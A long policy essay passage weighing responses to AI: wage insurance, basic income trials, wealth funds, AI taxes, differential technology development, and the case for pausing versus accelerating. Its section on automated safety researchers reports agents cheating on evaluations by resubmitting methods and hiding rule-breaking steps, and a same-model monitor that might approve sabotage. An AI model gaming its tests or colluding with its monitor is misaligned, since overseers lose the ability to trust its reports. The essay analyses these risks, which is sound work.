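The company does not advocate particular policies for the last stage. If unemployment reached about 10%, it would support rules that slow the displacement of workers, provided the rules applied to every firm.

Suppose a paralegal who earned $70,000 loses her job and can get another at $50,000. In Amodei's version of wage insurance, she would receive the $20,000 difference each year, while Anthropic's framework would cap the payment and end it after a set time. Either version gives her a reason to start a new career now rather than hold out for her old salary. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance raises employment enough to pay for itself, by reducing unemployment benefits and increasing income tax revenue. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.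 Wage insurance also doesn't help people who cannot find a job.

Retraining is the most popular remedy, but its effects have been modest. Anthropic published a review by the independent researcher David Roodman and its own economist Maxim Massenkoff that combined 56 randomised American studies. For every 100 people offered a place on a programme, two or three more end up in work than otherwise would. Each offer raises a person's earnings by about $1,000 a year and costs about $13,000, more than half of which the government recovers. Programmes that train people for a particular industry and place them with employers do several times better, but attempts to copy them have often failed. Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale.

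### Basic income and the OpenResearch trial

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Recipients keep it when they take a job, so it doesn't penalize earning the way benefits reserved for the poor do. Critics worry that people would work less anyway.

The nonprofit OpenResearch tested this in a trial that CBS News describes as one of the largest of its kind. Altman had said in 2016 that he wanted to fund such a study, partly because he thought technology might eliminate traditional jobs. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The programme chose 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in two states. Their household income averaged about $29,900, so the larger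 payment raised it by about 40%.

Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. The share of recipients in the labour force was 3.9 percentage points lower than in the control group, nearly twice the 2.0 points reported in an earlier version of the working paper. For each dollar of the transfer, households took in about 29 cents less from other sources, so $12,000 a year left them roughly $8,500 better off. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports no significant effect on the employment or hours of people over 30. Those under 30 were about four percentage points less likely to have a job, though the age breakdown was exploratory.

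These effects are moderate, and most recipients kept working. The effects would matter less in an economy short of jobs, where one person working less might leave an opening for another. But the trial paid a thousand people for three years in an economy with plenty of work, so it cannot show how wages or young people's career choices would change if everyone expected the payment for life.

### Giving the public a share of ownership

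A capital account gives each person investments instead of a regular payment. The federal government already offers accounts with an initial deposit at birth. Anthropic would extend them first to young adults and to workers in exposed occupations, and let holders withdraw money to retrain or move. The accounts can currently hold only broad-market index funds, and Anthropic would add shares in AI companies.

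The drawback of these accounts is that they take years to grow. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,225 in three years and $3,380 in eighteen. Opening one today may help a newborn but would do little for an accountant who loses her job in 2028. Anthropic acknowledges this and would combine the accounts with income support.

A public wealth fund pools investments and pays everyone from the returns. OpenAI proposed one in *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy, but The Decoder noted that the proposal does not specify where the money would come from. OpenAI also proposed a tax system that relies more on capital and a safety net that expands automatically when disruption passes set thresholds. It calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

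Senator Bernie Sanders' American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public received shares only in the AI part. Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout would give every American more than $1,000 a year. President Trump has also spoken of giving the public a share, and said that "the public will become very rich", according to Fortune (2026).

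Paying out five per cent of the fund's $7 trillion would take $350 billion a year. Roll Call (2026) reported that the fund could not sell its shares, so without other public money it would need that much in dividends. Since it would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Fast-growing companies usually reinvest their profits, and those building data centres need a lot of cash. If share prices fell, the public would receive less, because the payout depends on the value of the shares, although Sanders's office says the companies, rather than the government, would bear the losses.

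### Taxing AI use or windfall profits

Two-thirds of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, 2026). Large job losses would therefore reduce revenue just as more people needed support. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible ways to replace that revenue, from charges on data centres' electricity to public ownership.

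One proposal is a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In August 2026 Casar and two other House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). A large AI company would pay 2% of the value of the tokens it sells or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction and child care.

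The computer scientist Serena Booth, who supports the bill, says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), an announcement from Casar's office, that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. That is only partly true, because AI companies could earn large revenues from tools that help workers and would still owe the basic rate. A recession unrelated to AI would also raise the rate.

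Many economists object to taxing something that businesses use to produce other things. Under an AI tax, a clinic would pay more for AI that reads scans even if the clinic made no profit. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar replied that revenue from an AI tax would grow as AI displaced workers, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution think such a tax would slow adoption without raising enough to solve the country's debt problem. They would reform how capital as a whole is taxed, because its owners are likely to receive most of the gains.

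A windfall-profits tax would fall only on profits above a normal return. Suppose a company makes a $20 billion profit on a $100 billion investment, and a normal return is 8%. The windfall is $12 billion, and a 50% tax on it would raise $6 billion. The company would still have good reason to invest. But a company that made a loss would pay nothing, even if its products had replaced thousands of people.

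### What a 3% tax would pay for

Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models. The tax would have to raise about $3.2 trillion a year to pay each of the roughly 270 million American adults the $1,000 a month that OpenResearch's recipients got, before counting any savings on other benefits.

If the tax rate is *t*, taxable AI revenue is *R* and the number of adults is *N*, each adult can receive *tR*/*N* a year. The table shows the monthly payment for two rates and two levels of revenue, assuming the tax does not reduce the use of AI.

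| Taxable AI revenue per year | Monthly payment from a 3% tax | Monthly payment from a 30% tax |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $9 | $93 |
| $10 trillion | $93 | $926 |

Even the first row overstates what the tax would raise today, because AI companies earn much less than $1 trillion from their models. For a 3% tax to fund payments of $1,000 a month, they would need $108 trillion in annual revenue, more than three times the output of the American economy. Paying the same amount to ten million displaced workers would cost $120 billion a year, which a 3% tax could cover if revenue reached $4 trillion.

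How much a tax on AI companies' revenue raises depends mainly on how much of AI's value becomes revenue for those companies. Suppose competition makes AI so cheap that an employer can replace a worker paid $50,000 with software that costs $500. A 3% tax on the software then raises $15, while the $49,500 saved goes to the employer's owners or customers. Broad taxes on profits, capital income or consumption could reach that money. The case for relying on a tax on AI itself therefore weakens as AI gets cheaper.

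### Bargaining power and meaning

Workers can strike or leave, but people who live on a public payment have no work to withhold. They can vote, but a later government might still cut the payment. Korinek and colleagues note that the Industrial Revolution eventually increased demand for workers, whose economic gains brought them political influence. They warn that labour-saving technology could reduce both the demand for workers and their political influence.

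One reply is that a basic income gives people bargaining power because it lets them turn down bad jobs. The OpenResearch results offer little support for this. Recipients' spells without work lasted about 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months, but Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of the recipients' jobs.

Ownership is a better answer, since a government would find it harder to confiscate a person's capital account than to reduce a benefit. Sanders's fund would also use its voting shares to block company decisions that harmed the public. But seven commissioners nominated by the president would control those votes, so ordinary citizens would have only indirect influence.

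Amodei considers meaning more important than income and doubts that policy can provide it directly. He is optimistic because people still devote their lives to chess, although machines play it better. But very few people earn a living or public admiration from chess, while millions get company and a sense of being useful from ordinary jobs. In the trial, recipients' well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level. But most recipients still had jobs, so the result is weak evidence about life without work.

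In response, Casar's bill would pay for jobs instead of sending cash. Anthropic would also spend part of any surplus on work such as teaching and care, where the United States is already short of staff. These jobs would be worth funding even if people could find meaning elsewhere. But the government would have to find useful work for everyone it hired, which would become harder as AI improved.

### Countries with no AI companies to tax

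Redistribution within a country works only if the winners live or do business there. Korinek and colleagues warn that AI may make whole countries poorer by reducing the value of their labour and natural resources. The winners would then be abroad, where the losing country cannot tax them.

Korinek and colleagues propose international rules that would let countries tax transactions within their borders. A token tax could do this if governments charged it at the point of sale. A Kenyan bank that bought AI from an American company would then pay tax in Kenya, wherever the data centre was. Lucas Irwin of Oxford University examines this approach in *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*. McElroy (2026) reports in *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* that a think tank has suggested a token tax could help Britain's public finances.

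This works for a country that buys AI, but much less well for one that loses exports to AI. If an American bank replaces a call centre in the Philippines with software bought in the United States, the Philippines loses the wages and the income tax, and has no sale to tax in return. It would need help from the countries that gained, and Korinek and colleagues point out that such transfers are voluntary and limited. Many poorer countries would also struggle to deliver the money, since only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection.

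## Develop safety and defence ahead of capability

Some researchers propose differential technology development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones are ready before dangerous ones. The proposal is meant for harms that money cannot repair in the way it can replace a lost wage, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control of an AI system. A government can pursue this approach by funding protective technologies, delaying dangerous ones, or both.

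### Why order can matter more than speed

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed having defences in place before many independent powers could get the means of attack. He proposed this because he thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, since some country or company would break the rules. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the ban covers a weapon that copies itself. Governments and scientists can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first.

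Suppose a cheap method of making new viruses will spread in six years and a vaccine against them will take eight. People are then exposed for two years. If a general slowdown makes all research take 50% longer, the method spreads in nine years and the vaccine arrives in twelve, so people are exposed for three. If only the vaccine gets more money and it arrives in five years, people are not exposed. A slowdown therefore improves safety only if it slows protective work less than other research.

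In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks having vaccines first would have spared the Americas massive epidemics.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a way for research funders and regulators to compare technologies. It distinguishes safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, a co-author, gives an example of each: a coded lock makes a nuclear weapon itself safer, a seat belt limits the harm from a car crash, and solar power replaces fossil fuels.

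The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg also describes a case in which foresight failed badly. Soviet censors in the 1960s saw no military use for Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers later drew on it for a stealth bomber. Prediction is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as AI. It is much easier to tell that a vaccine or a software fix is protective than to tell whether a new AI model is.

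Protective work has an advantage over prohibition because, as Sandberg explains, it needs only one willing organisation. If ten organisations decide independently whether to start a project, and each has a 20% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 89%. At those odds, voluntary restraint would probably fail to stop a dangerous project, but a vaccine would probably get funded.

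People who apply this principle can still disagree about whether to hurry AI itself, depending on whether they treat superintelligence mainly as a defence or as a danger. In 2002 Bostrom favoured getting superintelligence early, because it could help people build defences against other technologies and they would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. Sandberg reports that this argument is still widely debated, and thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before there is a method of making it safe.

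### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a political case for the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called his version d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He argues that when people can protect themselves, governments have less reason to control them. For example, a more secure internet reduces the need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and faster vaccines reduce the pressure for compulsory measures in a pandemic.

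Buterin disagrees with Bostrom about surveillance, which Bostrom counted among the technologies worth promoting because it makes rules easier to enforce. Buterin distrusts plans that give a small group extreme power and depend on the group using it wisely. He prefers technologies such as air filters, cheap tests for airborne disease and vaccines with openly published designs.

Buterin is optimistic partly because people have repaired earlier damage, such as smog and the hole in the ozone layer. But those repairs came after years of visible harm, and people could not repair a permanent loss of control after it happened.

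Buterin partly accepted this view in *d/acc* (2025), although he offers defensive technology as an alternative to slowing down. The criticism he found most compelling was that defences may take decades, while strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, in which case speeding up defensive work would not be enough. He would begin with legal liability, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks to cause a catastrophe. If that was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop running unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week.

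### Finding software flaws and fixing them

In software security, capability can get ahead of defence even when everyone involved wants to help defenders. Someone has to find a flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, release it and persuade users to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws more than the other steps. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to search important software for flaws, and the company publishes a ledger of the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That is about 22 open reports for every fix, though some reports were probably too recent for anyone to have acted on them.

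An unrepaired flaw remains open to any attacker with a similar model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, estimates that Chinese and open-weight models (those anyone can download) trail the frontier by about eight months. In August it expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Keeping a model from the public therefore gives defenders a few months to repair flaws, and the value of the delay depends on how much they repair.

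IFP proposes two large programmes to repair software. For three years, Operation Patchlight would give AI security tools and free compute to the defenders of critical infrastructure, so that they could find and patch flaws in open-source code. The Great Refactor would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of code into Rust, a programming language that prevents common errors in how software handles memory. Translation could remove a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found, rather than one known flaw at a time as patching does.

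Both programmes would still need people who know the software to check the AI's work. Paying maintainers to do this may do more good than paying for another search. A government that funds searches could also require a tested fix with every report. Under Buterin's liability rule, a power company might have to pay for damage done through its hijacked computers, which would give it a reason to install fixes promptly. The rule would have to exempt unpaid maintainers, who might otherwise abandon their projects.

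IFP argues that defence is harder in biology because attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply much faster than the factories and equipment that defenders lack. As of mid-2025, studies had found no significant benefit to novices from using AI, but models have since improved on every biology benchmark. IFP would therefore start now on physical defences, which take time to build. Its proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling respirators and spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system that looks for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and in samples from travellers.

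### What would anyone do with the extra time?

Amodei asks this question about the early calls for a pause. He compares safety research on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but thinks today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from.

This is a problem for differential development. If nobody can study a dangerous behaviour until a model shows it, safety research cannot come entirely before capability. It can still come before the capability spreads or grows, which is all Bostrom's original rule required. Amodei's argument also needs a limit, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's, and a developer could use the argument to justify never slowing down.

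Drake Thomas of Anthropic, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, lists specific uses for the time, including understanding how models work internally, giving outside auditors more practice, investigating individual incidents in depth and preparing for biological attacks. In the same article, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond argues that human delays used to leave a gap between models for researchers to test the latest one and others to strengthen their systems. If AI builds its successors in days, someone will have to create that gap deliberately.

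### AI agents as safety researchers

How useful a year is also depends on who does the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of it. They chose ten failures with existing tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about half an hour of training per attempt. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

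The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(*score after training* − *original score*) / (*perfect score* − *original score*)

A model that rose from 40% to 85% would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage across three to five tests, and that mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. Chen and colleagues kept one more test hidden from the agents and rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

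The best-scoring method improved results on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers' ideas closed 20%. Those ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and covered seven of the ten failures. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

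The contest favoured the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose the measures and agents search for methods. The search is cheap, at about $4 per agent-hour. *Automated alignment researchers* reports that Anthropic's earlier trial on supervising stronger models, which used nine agents, cost about $18,000.

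Small models are also a limited test. In an early trial closer to real use, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored close to the released version on tests for the same ten failures, but a model can do well on all ten tests and still be unsafe in other ways.

Many important safety problems have no such score, so someone must judge whether a proposal is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Astra scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and two other new models scored close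 to 50%.

With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even the 60% was barely distinguishable from guessing. The models therefore show little sign of judgement on safety proposals, though they did show some on a broader test of research and engineering choices. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol made the right choice 59.7% of the time. An answer counted only if the model chose correctly whichever option came first, so random guessing would score 25%.

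Another difficulty is that the agents may be dishonest. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by luck, and others hid a step that broke the rules. The monitor that approved their code ran on the same model as the agents, so a model trying to sabotage the research might have approved its own work. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, proposes having agents do a great deal of the research that experiments can check, and using it to improve the methods for judging the rest, including ways to detect a model that is only pretending to cooperate.

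If that is the right plan, a slowdown would mainly give people more time. Agents can try 150 methods in two days, but people still have to build the tests, decide which problems matter and work out whether to trust the answers.

### The Institute for Progress framework

IFP's framework is meant to get this benefit without slowing innovation overall. An earlier IFP essay, *Preparing for Launch* by Fist, Burga and Hwang, argued that the order in which AI gains new abilities may matter as much as which abilities it gains. The August recommendations apply this idea to automated AI research. The government and companies would identify in advance which research activities could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute from that activity to safety research, society's defences or wider use of existing AI.

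IFP proposes five criteria for choosing policies now. The policies should target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth adopting even if AI research never becomes fully automated. They should also not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone could easily misuse. IFP's 23 recommendations fall into seven areas.

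| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies publish how much research they delegate to AI |
| Government capacity | At least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body |
| Risk management | CAISI drafts thresholds and plans for moving resources |
| Verification | Government and industry build a data centre whose use outsiders can check |
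| Resilience | Software repair and early warning of pathogens |
| American lead | Tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment |
| International cooperation | Joint guidelines through the US dialogue with China |

Most of these measures would be useful whether or not AI soon builds its own successors, so people who disagree about that could all support them. IFP also points out that with better defences, AI can become more capable before a slowdown is necessary.

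The weakness is that the thresholds do not exist yet. IFP does not think that current automation justifies moving resources, and it asks for guidelines rather than a commitment to follow them. It also estimates that AI's abilities in cyberattack and defence double about every five months. At that rate, those abilities would grow more than fivefold during a year spent drafting guidelines. A company that moved chips from research to customers would also earn more money, which it could later spend on research.

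### When the same work helps both sides

Bostrom accepted that a development which helps attack and defence equally does not improve security, unless it gives an advantage to countries one trusts. Much AI work seems to help both equally. A model that finds software flaws can help a hospital fix them or a thief exploit them. A capability team could probably make just as much use of Chen and colleagues' agents by replacing the deception tests with programming tests.

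Safety research can be worthwhile even if it also advances capability, as long as it advances safety more. If a month's work brings a safeguard forward by a month and a dangerous ability forward by a week, the gap between them narrows by three weeks. Some defensive gains also last. Once everyone has installed a fix for a software flaw, no attacker can use that flaw, however good their model. Some protective work, such as making respirators or translating old code into a safer language, has almost no use in an attack, so a funder worried about helping attackers can start there.

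It is much harder to give safety a lead in research judgement, because an agent that could reliably tell a good safety proposal from a bad one could probably do the same for capability proposals. IFP notes that forecasts of automated AI research usually depend on two abilities, software engineering and the sense of which experiments are worth trying. Better judgement would remove the main obstacle to automated safety research and one of the last obstacles to recursive self-improvement. Any advantage for safety would then have to come from rules about how AI is used, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, which exempts safety work.

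## Keep building at full speed

A policy that delays dangerous AI usually delays useful AI too. People who want to keep building at full speed think the benefits are so large, and restrictions so likely to do lasting damage, that governments should not slow development at all. Many also warn that a country that slows down will lose to a rival, but most of their other arguments would hold even if every country agreed to wait.

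### The benefits that a pause would postpone

In the summer of 2026, Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to ask for a pause, partly because Stanford researchers had used AI to create new viruses. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, sees the same research as a reason for rapid progress. The viruses attack bacteria and quickly overcame strains that had evolved resistance to a natural virus, so they might lead to treatments for infections that existing drugs no longer cure. Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also expects a pause to hold back new businesses, public services and farming.

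Londoño makes a similar argument about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents found a way in that the defenders had not thought of, and both companies learned from it. A well-staffed group of criminals might have found the same route with a somewhat weaker model. He therefore wants defenders to have the strongest models available, and thinks a pause would let attackers catch up.

These examples are a stronger argument against halting all AI than against halting only frontier development. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let people keep using existing models and working on drug discovery. A columnist for Semafor argues that today's models could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped now, provided companies built enough data centres to run them. A frontier pause mainly puts at risk the benefits that only much more capable AI could bring, such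 as treatments that reverse ageing. Those benefits would be by far the largest, but they are also the most speculative.

### What a year of waiting costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh the benefits of superintelligence against the danger. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.76% of everyone alive.

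Suppose that a superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, but that there is a chance *p* that it kills everyone at launch. If developers launch it today, a person survives with probability 1 − *p*. If they wait a year, the person has to live through that year and then through a launch with a lower risk, *p*′. With *d* as the share of people who die in a year, the chance of surviving both is (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*′). The two choices are equally good for people alive today when

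*p* − *p*′ = (1 − *p*) × *d*/(1 − *d*)

If the risk is 10% today, the right-hand side is 0.69 percentage points, so a year's delay is worth it if safety work during that year brings the risk below about 9.3%. If the risk is only 1%, safety work would have to remove three-quarters of it, bringing it down to 0.24%. So someone who already thinks AI is fairly safe has much more reason to hurry than someone who thinks it is dangerous.

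The assumption that AI would prevent every death strengthens the case for speed. If it prevented half of them, the fall in risk needed to justify a delay would be about half as large. The number of deaths caused by waiting also depends on what holds up the cures. If clinical trials and building drug factories take longer than the AI research, delaying the AI by a year may cause far fewer deaths than occur in a year.

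Bostrom begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at a risk *x* then lengthens the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The result is an argument against a permanent ban, such as the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. It is a weaker argument against a pause, because most supporters of a pause want to build advanced AI later.

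For that reason, Bostrom also works out how long to wait. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after it, *p*<sub>0</sub> the risk today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best time to launch is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Waiting is better as long as each further year removes more risk from the launch than it adds in ordinary deaths.

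| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The first row follows from the assumption that waiting would achieve nothing. If the risk falls very quickly, a short wait is enough. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate.

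Many of these delays are probably too short, even for someone who accepts the rest of the model. Bostrom models a life expectancy of 40 years by assuming that 2.5% of people die every year, more than three times the actual share. Most deaths come late in life, so few of the people with decades ahead of them would die during a short pause. Using the actual share, 0.76%, raises the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year from eight months to about eleven years. This overstates the change somewhat, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the best delay would still be years rather than months.

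Bostrom favours developing superintelligence quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system and can study it directly. The pause would be hard to carry out, because a company with a finished superintelligence would be under enormous pressure to use it.

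He adds that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so a government that gave priority to the worst off would launch sooner. Not everyone in those groups will agree. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström gives his age as 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. He calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

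Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. People should keep using it until

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, and average consumption is around $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. With these figures, people should go on until it reaches 10.

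How long that takes depends on how fast extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income brings the same benefit (log utility), *v* reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. They would use AI for 40 years and run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the benefits level off faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2%, *g*/*δ* would be only 5, and they should not use AI at all in either case.

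Jones chose the growth and risk figures for illustration, so the results mainly show how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions. His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk and calculates the highest level worth accepting. It also covers the case where AI halves the death rate, raising average life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast extra income loses its value | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
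|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (coefficient of 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (coefficient of 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth would not change the lower two rows of the middle column much, because a person can enjoy only so much of it. Longer life has a far larger effect because it is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, in that both concern the chance of being alive. The economic case for running a large risk therefore depends heavily on medicine. An AI that made people much richer but did not extend their lives would justify only a few per cent risk of extinction, unless extra income loses its value slowly.

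Both models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits.

### Counting future generations

One reason to disagree is that extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people alive today. But he notes that his earlier work, which also counted future generations, found that even a very long delay can be best if it makes extinction less likely.

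The break-even example shows why. Suppose the risk is 10% and a person counts ten future people for each person now alive. A catastrophe would then mean eleven times as many lives lost, while a year's delay would still mean losing only the people who die that year. The reduction in risk needed to justify the delay drops from 0.69 percentage points to about 0.06. With a thousand future people for each living one, it drops to 0.0007, and almost any useful safety work would justify a year's delay.

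The cut in risk needed to justify a delay does not fall all the way to that level if humanity faces other dangers that AI could remove. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching against the risk that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If pandemics and wars carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, and a successful superintelligence would end that risk, a year's delay must cut a 10% launch risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is still much less than the 0.69 points needed when only living people count.

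Jones found a case in which concern for future people supports accepting more risk from AI, rather than less. In a version of his model where AI brings unlimited wealth and the risk-aversion coefficient is 2, giving future people more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI does not affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer.

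But Jones compares using AI now with never using it. Giving it up forever would deny longer lives to all future generations, whereas a year's delay would deny them only to people who die during that year. His comparison leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which he says may be the best choice. His 91% figure is therefore an argument against abandoning AI for good, and someone who accepts it could still support a long pause.

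### Temporary rules and permanent powers

A pause may be hard to end. Mittal, in *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, compares it to the License Raj, the system of permits and quotas that India adopted after independence to direct scarce capital and stop the rich from dominating a poor country. Large companies hired lawyers and made friends in government, while rules meant to protect small producers kept them too small to export or employ many people. Mittal, who grew up in India as the government was dismantling the system, says it suppressed innovation for decades. He expects an AI pause to work the same way, because officials would have to define the forbidden work and decide who deserved an exception, and the largest companies would help them do it.

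This is one case, from an opinion article that gives no figures, and India was licensing ordinary business rather than a technology that might kill people. But it is a fair warning about rules with no end date. Rules can include end dates, as Finke's proposed limit and New York's order do.

Bostrom suggests that leaders might keep renewing a pause on superintelligence, much as someone who has decided to swim may stand at the edge of cold water and keep putting it off for another minute. This would be a particular risk if they were healthy enough to expect decades more of life, and their successors would have the same reason to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this while there are several developers, and worries more about a single international body with wide discretion.

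The other fear is what a government could do with the powers it needs to enforce a pause. Bostrom warns that a strong system of control, like the one Scher and colleagues' draft would require, could move the world towards totalitarian rule. If the government exempted its security agencies, AI development would shift from companies to the military, where there is less public oversight and a small group might use AI to seize power.

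How serious this is depends on what governments try to enforce. Preventing anyone in the world from training a large model requires extensive surveillance, whereas making a handful of companies wait 60 days before using their newest models for research requires auditors inside those companies. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new state powers, but it ends when a competitor catches up, and leads now last only a few months.

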